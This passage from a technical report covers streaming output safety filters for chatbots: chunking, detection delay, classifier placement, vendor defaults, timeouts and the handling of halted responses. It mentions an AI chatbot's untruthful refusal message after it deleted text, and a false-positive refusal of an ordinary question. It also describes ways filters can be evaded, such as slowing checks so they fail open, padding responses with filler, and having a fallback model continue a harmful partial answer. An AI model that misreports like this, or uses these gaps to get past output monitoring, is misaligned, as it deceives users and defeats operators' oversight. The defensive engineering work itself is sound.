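If each check took 0.6 seconds, the filter would fall another 0.1 seconds behind with each chunk, and the answer would finish 3.5 seconds late. The operator can prevent this backlog by having each check cover all the text written since the previous check began. The chunks would then settle at 36 tokens.

Buffering withholds the last 42 tokens the model wrote before the halt, which are the 30 in the failed chunk and the 12 written during the check. Whether this hides all the harmful text depends on the detection delay. The table shows how many tokens the user sees, counting from the first harmful one.

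| Detection delay | Asynchronous | Buffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 13–42 | 0 |
| 8 tokens | 21–50 | 0–8 |
| 17 tokens | 30–59 | 0–17 |
| 90 tokens | 103–132 | 61–90 |

When the filter is three chunks late, the buffer has already released two to three chunks of harmful text, which the user also had to wait for.

Larger chunks make it more likely that the filter fires before the harmful text leaves the buffer, but they lengthen the wait for the first text to appear. The last column of the next table assumes a detection delay of 17 tokens and that harmful text is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk.

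| Chunk size | Checks per 900 tokens | Added wait, buffered | Harmful tokens shown, asynchronous (no detection delay) | Harm fully withheld, buffered (17-token delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 0.45 s | 13–27 | Never |
| 30 | 30 | 0.7 s | 13–42 | 43% |
| 120 | 8 | 2.2 s | 13–132 | 86% |

The operator can also keep 30-token chunks and release each one only after the next has passed too. The first text then appears after 1.2 seconds instead of 0.7, but the user sees no harmful text if the filter detects it within 30 tokens. This is better than using 120-token chunks, at least if detection rarely takes longer than 30 tokens.

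### Text that spans two chunks

A chunk often can't be judged alone. "Add the powder slowly and keep the mixture below 40 degrees" could come from a dessert recipe or from instructions for making an explosive. Lenin and colleagues make the same point about "Sure, here is the recipe", which is harmful or harmless depending on the question. The classifier therefore needs the prompt and the earlier text with each new chunk, although it can reuse stored computation instead of reprocessing that text.

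Very long answers can exceed the classifier's training length, which is 2,048 tokens for HaloGuard 2.0. Lenin and colleagues score such answers in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, because an attacker could add filler to push harmful text outside a single window. The two windows cover roughly twice the training length, so about a third of a 6,000-token answer would still not be scored.

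Filters that search for fixed phrases have a simpler version of the problem. If "potassium" ends one chunk and "cyanide" begins the next, a filter that searches each chunk separately misses the phrase. Starting each chunk with the last few words of the previous one solves this for short phrases. But *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) points out that no fixed overlap is enough for a pattern like "this word, then that word later on the same line", because any amount of text can come between the two words.

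Frost's filter instead stores how much of each pattern has matched so far, and it withholds the chunk that completes a match. In 101,653 test cases it always made the same decision as a search of the whole text repeated at every chunk. (Frost founded the company whose product uses the filter, and nobody outside it has repeated the tests.)

Where a chunk ends can still change whether the filter blocks the text. One of Frost's examples blocks text that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If a chunk ends just before the "s" in "shapes", the filter matches "shape" and blocks text that would have passed had the word arrived in one piece. Ending chunks only at spaces or punctuation avoids this.

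Speed is a weak reason to choose between the two methods. For a response of 16,384 characters in 128-character chunks (about 37 tokens each), Frost's filter took 30 milliseconds in total and repeated searching took 48. With 512-character chunks, repeated searching was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29. All of these times are tiny compared with the more than a minute that a model writing 60 tokens a second would need to produce the response.

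### SentGuard and StreamSafe

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, holds back one chunk of text at a time and checks it while the guarded model writes the next. These chunks are called sentences, but the software cuts at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, even inside decimal numbers and web addresses. The average chunk is only about 10 tokens. A block of code with little punctuation could be held back for a long time, so an operator should set a maximum length.

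Yu and colleagues built the StreamSafe dataset to train and test the filter. It contains about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones, covering eight categories of harm. Some of the conversations start from simulated harmful requests that language models answered both safely and unsafely, and the rest come from the public Aegis 2.0 dataset. The annotations for each unsafe response include the first sentence with evidence of harm. For training, the software cuts the responses as follows:

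1. From a safe response, it takes one early prefix and the full text, both labelled safe.
2. From an unsafe response, it takes up to two prefixes that end before the harmful sentence, labelled safe.
3. From the same unsafe response, it takes up to three prefixes ending at or just after that sentence, plus the full text, all labelled unsafe.

SentGuard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B that writes a verdict of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by the type of response, the level of risk and the category of harm. Because the verdict comes first, the delivery software can act on it before the rest is complete. In the streaming tests, "uncertain" counted as a flag.

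Training starts with full conversations only. It then adds the prefixes, using the loss

L = L_full + 4 · L_prefix

Both terms are the usual cross-entropy for predicting the words of the correct annotation, the first on full responses and the second on prefixes. On WildGuardTest, adding the prefixes raised the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. This gain may be just the effect of a lower threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the gain persists at later sentences, but a lower threshold would also catch more there. The false-positive rate without prefix training would settle the question, but they don't report it.

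The next table compares SentGuard with a token-level filter and two full-response filters, which were run on each prefix as if it were a complete response. "Caught early" is the share of harmful responses flagged within two sentences. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of safe responses flagged at any prefix. The first two numeric columns are averages over four public benchmarks.

| Filter | Caught early, public sets | Wrongly flagged, public sets | Caught early, StreamSafe | Wrongly flagged, StreamSafe |
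|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard 4B | 90.7% | 8.1% | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B (token-level) | 77.8% | 8.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (full-response) | 84.3% | 11.8% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard 7B (full-response) | 84.7% | 16.6% | 61.5% | 45.2% |

On the public sets, SentGuard catches considerably more harmful content early than a token-level filter twice its size, at about the same false-positive rate. Its lead on StreamSafe is much larger, partly because it was trained on data made in the same way. When the filters judge complete responses, SentGuard loses its lead on the public sets, with an average F1 of 86.2, compared with 86.8 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 86.5 for WildGuard.

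These timing scores count sentences from the start of the response. SentGuard's first flag comes at sentence 1.7 on average, but an operator can't tell from that whether the flag came before the harm began or how long after. Yu and colleagues could have measured this on StreamSafe, where they had already marked the first harmful sentence.

For an average response of 160 tokens, SentGuard runs 16 checks, a token-level filter runs 160 and a full-response filter runs one. SentGuard's time saving over token-level filtering is less than tenfold because each of its checks takes longer. At 36 milliseconds each, its 16 checks take 0.58 seconds. According to Kavumba and colleagues, the 3B StreamGuard takes 6 milliseconds per token, or 0.96 seconds for the whole response. This comparison is rough because the hardware and software may well have differed.

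Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying finished responses at assumed writing speeds. If the model stopped and waited for each check, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. If the checks run while the model keeps writing, the response finishes only 36 milliseconds late at any speed up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, chunks fill faster than SentGuard can check them, and the published delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds, though their formula gives 107.

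These figures describe the end of the response and leave out the wait at the beginning. At 60 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 0.17 seconds to fill and 0.04 seconds to check, so the first text appears about 0.2 seconds late. That is still much shorter than the 0.7 seconds in the example with 30-token chunks.

### Where the classifier runs

An operator can run the classifier inside the guarded model, beside it on the same GPU (the processor that runs the model), or on separate hardware. The table gives measured overhead from 2025 and 2026. The H100 is a data-centre GPU and the A6000 is a workstation GPU.

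| Filter | Where it ran | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 1B and 8B | Its own H100 | 3.2 and 9.5 ms per token |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | Its own H100 | 22.2 ms per token for one response, 23.7 ms for 64 at once |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | Same A6000 as a 0.6B guarded model | 86% more time per token |
| ToRA | Inside the same 0.6B model | 3.5% more time per token |
| SingProbe, an activation probe | Inside the same 0.6B model | 1.6% more time per token |
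| Kelp | Inside an 8B model | 1.9% more time |
| PGuard | Inside a 122B model | 0.8% to 2.3% more time |

The 86% comes from a chatbot running on a single user's machine. To write each token for one user, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculations. With a second model of the same size, the GPU has to read that model's weights too, so the time per token nearly doubles, from about 3.0 to 5.5 milliseconds. The proportion would be smaller with a larger guarded model. If that model wrote 60 tokens a second, the same 2.5 milliseconds would add about 15%.

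Zibakhsh and colleagues propose ToRA, which runs the safety check in the same pass that computes the guarded model's next token. The check uses the guarded model's own weights, with small adapters in the top half of its layers, and the GPU reads each shared weight once for both jobs. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, ToRA caught 83.6% of harmful responses, close to the 84.7% caught by the separate filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream, and well above the probe's 71.8%. ToRA's low overhead depends on custom GPU code, since the same design added 15% to 52% with standard software. Zibakhsh and colleagues tested only one small guarded model, and they used Qwen3Guard-Stream to find where the harm begins in the unsafe training responses.

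Companies that serve many users generate tokens for a whole batch of responses at once. *PGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, warns that waiting for a safety score at the wrong point can stall every response in the batch, which adds far more delay than calculating the score. *PGuard* avoids this by sending its scores out alongside the tokens.

A classifier on separate hardware doesn't slow the guarded model, but it has to keep up with it. Kavumba and colleagues divide the time for one verdict by the time the guarded model takes per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. The 8B StreamGuard has a ratio of 0.97 when it guards an 8B Llama 3 model and 0.10 when it guards the 70B version. A ratio of 0.97 leaves almost no room for slowdowns or network delay. If the classifier is a remote service, T includes the round trip. At 60 tokens a second, a 20-millisecond round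 trip exposes about one more token.

Batching increases the classifier's total throughput but doesn't reduce the delay for any one user. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is 23.7 milliseconds divided by the 64 responses it scores together, but each user still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. At that rate HaloGuard can score 42 tokens a second in each response, so with a model writing 60 a second, it would be more than six seconds behind by the end of a 900-token answer. Scoring several tokens per pass should fix this, because most of the time for a single response is spent starting the GPU's operations rather than doing the calculations.

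The operator also needs enough capacity for busy periods. In the example, 1,000 simultaneous responses produce 2,000 chunks a second. If each check takes 0.2 seconds, about 400 checks are in progress at any moment. If the operator can't run that many at once, checks queue and T grows.

### When a check doesn't come back

Most of the latencies above are averages or medians, which understate the effect of slow checks because each answer needs many checks. If one check in 100 takes a full second, about 26% of answers with 30 checks will include at least one that slow. In buffered mode, the user may not notice a slow check in the middle of an answer because they are still reading earlier text, but they have nothing to read during a slow check on the first chunk.

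Some checks will fail completely, so the operator needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. Stopping the response is called failing closed. If one check in 10,000 times out, failing closed cuts off 0.3% of answers that need 30 checks, three times as many as a 0.1% limit on false halts would allow. It also makes the chatbot unavailable whenever the classifier service is down.

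Delivering the text unchecked is called failing open. It keeps the chatbot running, but an outage removes the filter for everyone, and an attacker who can slow the checks, perhaps with extremely long prompts, can switch the filter off. Asynchronous mode fails open unless the operator programs a different behavior, because the text appears even if no verdict arrives.

Buffered mode allows a compromise in which the filter keeps the chunk in the buffer and tries again, which delays the answer but doesn't lose it. If the second attempt also fails, the operator could release that one chunk and hold the next until a check succeeds. A classifier that reads the whole response will cover the skipped chunk in that later check, so a single failure exposes at most 30 unchecked tokens. The last chunk has no later check, so the filter should not release it without a verdict. For the most dangerous subjects,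 such as chemical weapons, stopping is probably the better rule for every chunk.

If a classifier stores its earlier computation and its server crashes, the replacement must process the response from the beginning before it can judge the next chunk. Frost recommends keeping the text so far so that the replacement can do this, and using the same version of the policy until the response ends. Operators should also log timeouts separately from halts, because the two look identical to the user but raising the threshold doesn't reduce timeouts.

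## Buffered and asynchronous modes in commercial services

Commercial services make many of the decisions about buffers, chunks and timeouts for their customers. Microsoft and AWS hold text back until a filter has checked it, unless the customer chooses faster delivery. Once a developer turns streaming on, NVIDIA's toolkit sends text before a filter has checked it by default.

### What each service does by default

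Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, sells access to OpenAI's models with a filter switched on for every customer. In the default mode, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it, and releases it as one chunk if it passes. If the text fails, the customer's program gets an error instead. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the standard settings block hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm that the filter rates as medium or high severity.

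The alternative, called Asynchronous Filter, sends each token at once and delivers the verdicts later. Zarfati (2023) announced it in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* before it was available even as a preview. In October 2024, customers still needed Microsoft's approval to use it. Now any customer can choose it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The filter policy's "mode" property shows which mode an Azure deployment uses. For the asynchronous mode, Microsoft's *RaiPolicyProperties interface* gives the current value as "Asynchronous_filter" and the older name as "Deferred".

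Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models from several companies, offers the same two modes for its filters, which it calls guardrails. In the default buffered mode, which AWS calls synchronous, each check covers one or more chunks, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. The value for asynchronous mode is "ASYNCHRONOUS" in one of Bedrock's streaming interfaces and "async" in the one that AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* covers, so a developer who switches between them has to change it.

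Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have separate settings. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a draft for the company's European Sovereign Cloud, says an agent doesn't stream its final response unless the developer turns streaming on. If it is on, the guardrail runs about every 50 characters by default.

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers run themselves. Its output checks, called output rails, normally wait for the whole response, but developers can enable streaming for them. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the rails then check chunks of 200 tokens, each with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. The "stream_first" setting is also on by default, so the user gets each chunk before the rails check it. A developer who enables streaming and changes nothing else therefore gets asynchronous mode, perhaps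 without realizing it.

When Google's Gemini models block a response, they return a finish reason, a short code for why the text stopped. If a safety filter stops a streamed response, the code is "SAFETY" and the content field is empty, according to Google Cloud's reference entry, which doesn't give the amount of text in each check. Google Cloud also has a separate filtering service, Model Armor. Its client library gained methods for checking streams in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Version history*. Google Cloud calls the two modes "buffered" and "real time", which suggests the same choice that Azure and Bedrock offer.

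OpenAI's own API and Azure both serve OpenAI's models, but they handle streamed output differently. With streaming on, OpenAI's API sends text as the model writes it, and the optional moderation scores arrive too late to halt the response. Microsoft's promises about its filter no longer apply when a developer moves from Azure to OpenAI's API.

| Service | Default mode | Unit checked | Signal on a halt | Can text appear before its check? |
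|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Buffered | One buffer of text; up to about 1,000 characters in asynchronous mode | Finish reason "content_filter" | Only in asynchronous mode |
| Amazon Bedrock | Buffered; agents don't stream the final response | One or more chunks; 50 characters for agents | Bedrock blocks later chunks | Only in asynchronous mode |
| NeMo Guardrails | Whole response; asynchronous once streaming is on | 200 tokens plus 50 of context | JSON error object in the stream | Yes, unless "stream_first" is off |
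| Gemini on Google Cloud | Not specified | Not specified | Finish reason such as "SAFETY", with no content | Not specified |
| OpenAI API, moderation scores | Whole response; text first once streaming is on | Full output | None; the developer has to act on the scores | Yes, when streaming |

### How far behind a verdict can be

In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. At 3.5 characters per token, Anthropic's figure for its Claude models, that is about 286 tokens, or 175 words, which a model writing 60 tokens a second produces in 4.8 seconds. At 4 characters per token, it would be 250 tokens and 4.2 seconds. An answer shorter than about 1,000 characters can be complete before any signal arrives. Harmful text that the filter fails to recognise never produces a signal.

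Most of the lag probably comes from waiting for enough text to check, rather than from the checks themselves. This wait is the term w in the exposure formula d + w + v·T. Microsoft says the signal comes in increments of up to about 1,000 characters. It estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, such as the prompt or the output. At 60 tokens a second, the model writes only 3 to 6 tokens in that time.

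Suppose the poaching guide starts at token 200 of an answer that streams through Azure in asynchronous mode. The model reaches that token after 3.3 seconds, and if the filter detects the guide at once, the signal arrives by about 8.1 seconds. Someone reading from the top at four words a second takes about 30 seconds to reach the guide. An application that removes the text promptly can therefore keep it from this reader, but not from a user who scrolls ahead or whose software saves the stream.

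The conversion differs for other languages. A thousand characters of Chinese contain much more information than a thousand characters of English and usually take more tokens. An operator serving Chinese or Japanese users should measure the lag instead of relying on the 4.8-second figure.

NeMo's default chunk of 200 tokens takes 3.3 seconds to write and contains about 120 words. If harmful text starts at the beginning of a chunk, the user gets all 200 tokens before the rails run. NVIDIA gives two accounts of what happens while the chunk fills. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the user gets each token as the model writes it, and the toolkit collects a copy for checking. In the diagram with the configuration settings, the toolkit collects a full chunk and then releases it. If the diagram is right, the user waits 3.3 seconds for the first text, and that text is still unchecked.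 A developer can find out which account is right by logging when the tokens arrive.

The 50-character interval for Bedrock agents is much shorter, at about 14 tokens or a quarter of a second, so a 900-token answer takes 63 guardrail calls. The intervals can split words. In an AWS example with a three-character interval, "Agent" arrives as "Age" and "nt". Splits are rarer at 50 characters, but a filter that searches for fixed phrases still has to allow for them. AWS's guide gives no limit on the lag for ordinary model streams in asynchronous mode.

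Buffered modes can also make text arrive in bursts, which developers notice. *Azure OpenAI stream with functions doesn't work* (Gavro, October 2023) includes a log in which 262 lines of a streamed response arrived within the same second. A Microsoft employee replied that content filtering can have this effect, especially for Asian languages. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular developer toolkit AI SDK, describes Azure's streaming as slow and "in big chunks". It includes a fix from users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter.

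That fix displays text before it has been checked, to solve a partly cosmetic problem. The same page also recommends smoothStream, a function in the toolkit that releases text at a steadier pace. Smoothing doesn't make the first words appear sooner, but it's worth trying first because it makes large chunks look less abrupt and the user still sees only text that has passed the filter.

### How the verdict reaches the application

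Azure's asynchronous mode sends two kinds of message in the same stream. Some contain new text and no verdict. The others, called annotations, contain a verdict and no text. Each annotation has three numbers that show which characters it applies to:

- The start offset and end offset mark the range of text covered by the annotation.
- The check offset marks how far the service has finished checking. It never goes down.

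An application should rely on the check offset and treat all text after it as pending, even if an annotation rates that text "safe". In one of Microsoft's samples, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts writing them. An annotation for characters 65 to 1,056 rates the text safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next message covers the same range, reports protected material (text that the filter recognises as already published), and ends the stream with the finish reason "content_filter". The check offset is still 65 in both messages, so the service had not finished checking any of the lyrics.

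The flagged range in that sample is 991 characters long, close to the guaranteed limit, and covers the whole response up to that point. The start and end offsets, which Microsoft calls "low-granularity", don't identify the offending line, so the application has to remove the whole range or guess which part caused the problem.

The offsets count from the start of the prompt, so they have to be converted to positions on the screen. In the lyrics sample, the user's message is 33 characters long, but the response begins at 65. In the other sample, the message "What is color?" is 14 characters long, and the response begins at 44. The extra 30 or so characters are probably formatting that the service adds around the message. A developer who subtracted only the length of the user's message would remove the wrong text, so the first start offset in the stream is a better guide to where the response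 begins.

The colour sample also shows how an application could miss a verdict. The message with the finish reason "stop", which normally means that the model has finished, arrives before the last annotation. That annotation extends the checked range from character 198 to character 571, so an application that closes the connection at "stop" never receives the verdict on most of the answer. The application should keep reading until the marker that closes the stream. It also shouldn't wait for the check offset to reach the end of the text, because in this sample the offset never gets past 506.

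NeMo signals a halt by putting a JSON error object (structured data meant for a program) into the stream, with the name of the rail and the code "content_blocked". NVIDIA's sample code prints every chunk that arrives, so an application built directly on it would show the user this raw error message. Gemini has more specific finish reasons than "SAFETY". For example, Google Cloud lists separate codes for sensitive personal information, prohibited content and text that may be a recitation from a source. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filter empties the content field of a blocked response and gives the model no feedback. An empty field in the last message can't recall text from earlier ones, so the application needs its own record of what it has already shown. (Anthropic's API has a refusal signal of its own.)

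### What the customer takes on

In asynchronous mode, the vendor's job largely ends when it sends the signal. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications read the annotations and act on them, for example by redacting the text or showing the user safety information. NVIDIA says the caller is responsible for dealing with objectionable text that may already have reached the user. NVIDIA also claims in its post that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed, but this is true only with "stream_first" turned off.

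Some of the risk is legal. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment protects customers against certain copyright claims over model output, but it may not cover text that the filter flags as protected material only after delivery. In the "Hey Jude" sample, the customer has shown the user nearly 1,000 characters of the song and may have no protection if the publisher complains. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for keeping their applications within its code of conduct, whichever mode they use.

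Asynchronous mode on Bedrock can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, presumably because masking has to happen before the text leaves the service. This matters even when nobody is trying to misuse the chatbot. A support assistant that reads customer records might repeat a phone number in a harmless answer, and the filter should then hide the number and let the answer continue. An operator who relies on masking should stay in synchronous mode.

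Buffered mode doesn't remove every risk. According to Microsoft, if Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, so it fails open in the terms of the previous section. Microsoft's example is a call without streaming, but the rule as worded covers any request. When filtering fails, the response includes an error object indicating that the contents were not filtered. An application for a sensitive use has to check for this object and withhold the text, because nothing else distinguishes the answer from one that passed the filter.

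With streaming off, Azure normally returns no text when the filter blocks a response, but in rare cases it returns part of a long one. Applications should therefore check the finish reason on every call. In both streaming modes, Microsoft charges for the prompt and for the tokens the model generated before the halt, including those the user never sees.

### Choosing a mode by use

Buffered mode is the sensible starting point for a public chatbot, because anyone can use the service, including people who record the stream and so keep any text that is removed afterwards. It is the default on both Azure and Bedrock, and Microsoft recommends it for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

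NVIDIA's example of a safety-first configuration for NeMo uses 300-token chunks with "stream_first" off, so the first text appears after five seconds of generation plus the time for the check. Chunks of 50 tokens would reduce the five seconds to 0.8, but each check would cover at most 100 tokens of the answer, because the context comes from the previous chunk. NVIDIA warns that even chunks of 128 tokens risk missing violations that span more than one chunk. A chunk of 100 to 150 tokens, which takes about two seconds to generate, is a reasonable compromise to test.

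An internal tool is a better candidate for asynchronous mode because its users are employees, the operator usually knows who they are, and a brief glimpse of a bad sentence is unlikely to do much damage. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, provided that the application can redact text and has other safety controls. Tools that handle personal data or send output straight to customers still call for buffering. An operator with mixed uses may not need separate deployments. Azure lets a program specify a different filter configuration for each call, and that configuration includes the streaming mode, so it should be possible to buffer only the sensitive requests, though this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

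Voice applications can use asynchronous filtering, even though a spoken sentence can't be redacted, because speech is much slower than text generation. At 150 words a minute, a 900-token answer takes almost four minutes to speak but only 15 seconds to generate. If the poaching guide begins at token 200, the speech reaches it after about 49 seconds, while Azure's asynchronous signal arrives by about 8 seconds. The application can cancel the rest of the speech before the user hears any of the guide.

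The opening of a response is the weak point, because harmful text there could be spoken before the filter's verdict arrives. To prevent this, an application can use buffered mode or hold the audio until the check offset has passed the first few sentences. This applies only to systems that turn a model's text into speech in a separate step, because Azure offers the two modes for text, not for models that produce audio directly.

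The right mode for code depends on how the code will be used. If a program will run or parse it, streaming has little value because the program can't use half a function. The operator can wait for the full output and check it once before passing it on. If a programmer reads the code as it appears, asynchronous mode feels much faster, which is presumably why Microsoft lists development tools among its uses. But the copyright exception could matter most for code, since one of Azure's output filters looks for matches with public source code. A company that plans to ship the code and wants Microsoft's protection has good reason to stay with the buffered default.

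## What happens to a response after it is halted

A halt in asynchronous mode usually leaves part of an answer on the user's screen. In the poaching example, that might be 200 harmless tokens and the first 30 tokens of the guide. The application can keep this fragment and explain why it stops, remove it, replace it with a refusal, or have another model continue it.

The application has to handle two copies of the partial response, one on the user's screen and one in the conversation history. It normally sends the history with every new request because the model keeps no memory between requests. If the application deletes the partial response only from the screen, the model still receives it on the next turn, and a user who types "go on" may get more of it. If the application deletes it only from the history, the user can still quote text that the history no longer contains.

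A company that provides a model through an API can't recall text it has already sent, so the customer's application has to do both jobs. In Azure's asynchronous mode, the application may get the signal late.

| Option | What the user knows | What the user can still copy | What remains in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fragment | Where the answer stopped, and why if a notice gives the reason | Everything displayed | The fragment, unless the application deletes it |
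| Remove it | That text has disappeared | Nothing new, but earlier copies and recordings survive | The fragment, unless the application deletes it there too |
| Replace it with a refusal | Whatever the refusal tells them | Nothing new, but earlier copies and recordings survive | The refusal, if the application stores it in place of the fragment |
| Let another model continue | That the model changed, if the interface shows it | Everything displayed | The fragment and the continuation |

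In buffered mode, the text the user has seen already passed the filter, so the simplest choice is usually to leave it in place with a short notice. In asynchronous mode, the text that caused the halt may already be on screen, and leaving it there gives the user unlimited time to copy it.

### Removing text the user has seen

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot deleted text as the journalist Kevin Roose watched. He had asked about its "shadow self". According to BigDATAwire (2023), an answer about hacking banks and nuclear plants vanished soon after it appeared, and so did a later one about making a deadly virus. LBC, a British radio station, reported that a deleted message was replaced with "Sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to talk about this."

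DeepSeek's chatbot did much the same in January 2025, for censorship rather than safety. When users asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the chatbot began to answer, then deleted the text and suggested another topic, Fortune (2025) reported. When the news agency AFP asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the chatbot accurately listed the allegations, but the answer disappeared after a couple of seconds, according to Taipei Times (2025).

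In each case, reporters could still describe the deleted text. A couple of seconds is long enough to take a screenshot, and the deletion was itself something to report. These are accounts of individual conversations, so they don't show how often ordinary users read or copy text before it is deleted. An operator could estimate this by logging how long flagged text stays on the screen and how often users copy from it, although the logs wouldn't include screenshots or recordings.

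Bing's replacement message was also untrue, because the user had just read an answer on the subject. A notice that a safety filter stopped the response would be more honest, and a user with a harmless question would know that rephrasing might help. OpenAI now uses the notice "This content can't be shown" for some cybersecurity and biology requests. When a request needs extra safety checks, users may also be able to retry with a faster, possibly less capable model.

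### Anthropic's refusal signal

Anthropic's API returns a halted response as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". Streaming has worked this way since the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The model declines requests in ordinary text, so this stop reason shows that the filter halted the response.

Another field can contain an explanation and one of five categories. The table is based on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* as of November 2026.

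| Category | What it covers | Charge if the refusal comes before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| "bio" | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Attempts to get the model's internal reasoning into the response | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

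The category can also be empty, so software should check the stop reason rather than rely on finding a category. When the category is empty, a refusal before any output is free. Anthropic also warns developers not to parse the explanation, because its wording can change.

If the filter fires before the model has written anything, the response is empty. Anthropic still charges for the prompt in three categories where it says false positives are low, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who sends 100,000 such prompts of 500 tokens each pays for 50 million input tokens, even if the filter refuses every one. A biologist whose harmless question is refused by mistake also pays. As recently as June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers that Anthropic didn't charge for input when a refusal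 came before any output.

If the filter fires during the response, Anthropic charges for the prompt and all the text already streamed, whatever the category. If a 900-token answer is halted at token 230, the customer pays for the prompt and 230 output tokens. If another model then takes over, the customer also pays for that model's work at that model's rates.

Retrying with a second model costs more in a long conversation, because the second model can't use the first model's cached computation for earlier turns. According to June figures from Bricken and colleagues, writing 10,000 tokens to a new five-minute cache costs as much as 12,500 ordinary input tokens, while reading them from an existing cache costs as much as 1,000. Anthropic offers a "fallback credit" that removes this extra cost for most models. The API applies the credit automatically when it performs the retry itself, but developers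 who write their own retry have to claim it.

### Letting another model continue

With server-side fallback, the API retries a refused request on another model within the same call. The developer must enable this on each request, either by letting Anthropic choose the fallback model for the category of refusal or by naming up to three models to try in order. Only a filter's refusal triggers the switch, so an overloaded model still returns an ordinary error. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for attempts to extract reasoning, so those refusals stand if the developer leaves the choice to Anthropic.

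OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which automated monitors send high-risk cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field.

Falling back to a weaker model makes a false alarm much less disruptive, so an operator can set a stricter filter. The day after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This was an absurd false positive, but a weaker model can explain protein well.

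Switching to a weaker fallback model works best when the danger comes from the first model's unusual ability, such as finding new ways into computer systems. A weaker model's guide to poaching could be just as harmful as a stronger one's, so the fallback model needs refusal training or its own filter for ordinary harmful requests.

The result of a halt partway through depends on whether the customer is streaming. Suppose the filter stops the poaching answer at token 230:

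- **With streaming**, the 230 tokens stay. A marker in the stream shows where the model changed, and the fallback model receives the partial text and continues from it.
- **Without streaming**, the API leaves the 230 tokens out of the response. The fallback model answers from the beginning and never sees them, although the customer still pays for them.

The difference makes sense because a streaming customer already has the text and the API can't take it back. But a streamed answer then begins with 30 tokens of the poaching guide, while a non-streamed answer to the same request may contain none of it. An operator who tests fallback only with streaming off won't see this problem.

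A fallback model given the start of a harmful set of instructions may also continue them, because language models tend to carry on in the direction of the text they receive. Bricken and colleagues note that developers normally can't make Claude Opus 4.8 continue a partly written answer, but that a refusal partway through Fable 5's response creates an exception. Opus has its own safeguards, which may stop the continuation, but Anthropic doesn't say how often they need to.

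### When to discard the partial text

*Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat any partial output from a refusal as incomplete and discard it. Further down, Anthropic says that when fallback happens during a stream, nothing the customer has received becomes invalid. These instructions sound contradictory, but they apply to different endings:

- If the final stop reason is "refusal", no model has completed the answer, and the application should discard the fragment. This includes cases where every fallback model also refused.
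- If a fallback model finishes the answer, the final stop reason is a normal one. The fragment is then the first part of a complete response, and the application should keep it.
- If the developer writes the retry, either approach is possible. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* allows the developer to repeat the request unchanged, so that the new model starts again, or to add the partial text so that it continues.

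When the first model stops, a streaming application can't yet determine which ending applies. It has to read to the end of the stream first.

When a streamed fallback succeeds, the API keeps the partial text by default, but an operator can choose to start again, which is probably safer for severe subjects. The application would remove the partial text from the screen and send only the original request to the fallback model. The user waits longer and may notice the change, but the new answer doesn't have to continue from a harmful opening.

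Switching models can also affect quality. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested conversations that one model began and another finished. On CoQA, a benchmark of successive questions about a passage, switching from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2 lowered the score by about 0.04 compared with no switch. Switching from Gemini 3 to GPT-5-nano raised it by about the same amount, possibly because the stronger model had given the weaker one a better start. The effect depended on the direction of the switch, so results for one direction can't be assumed to hold for the reverse.

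Those models changed between turns, but a streaming fallback can happen mid-sentence. An operator could test this with a design like the one in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which keeps the user's messages identical and varies when the second model takes over.

### Refused text in the history

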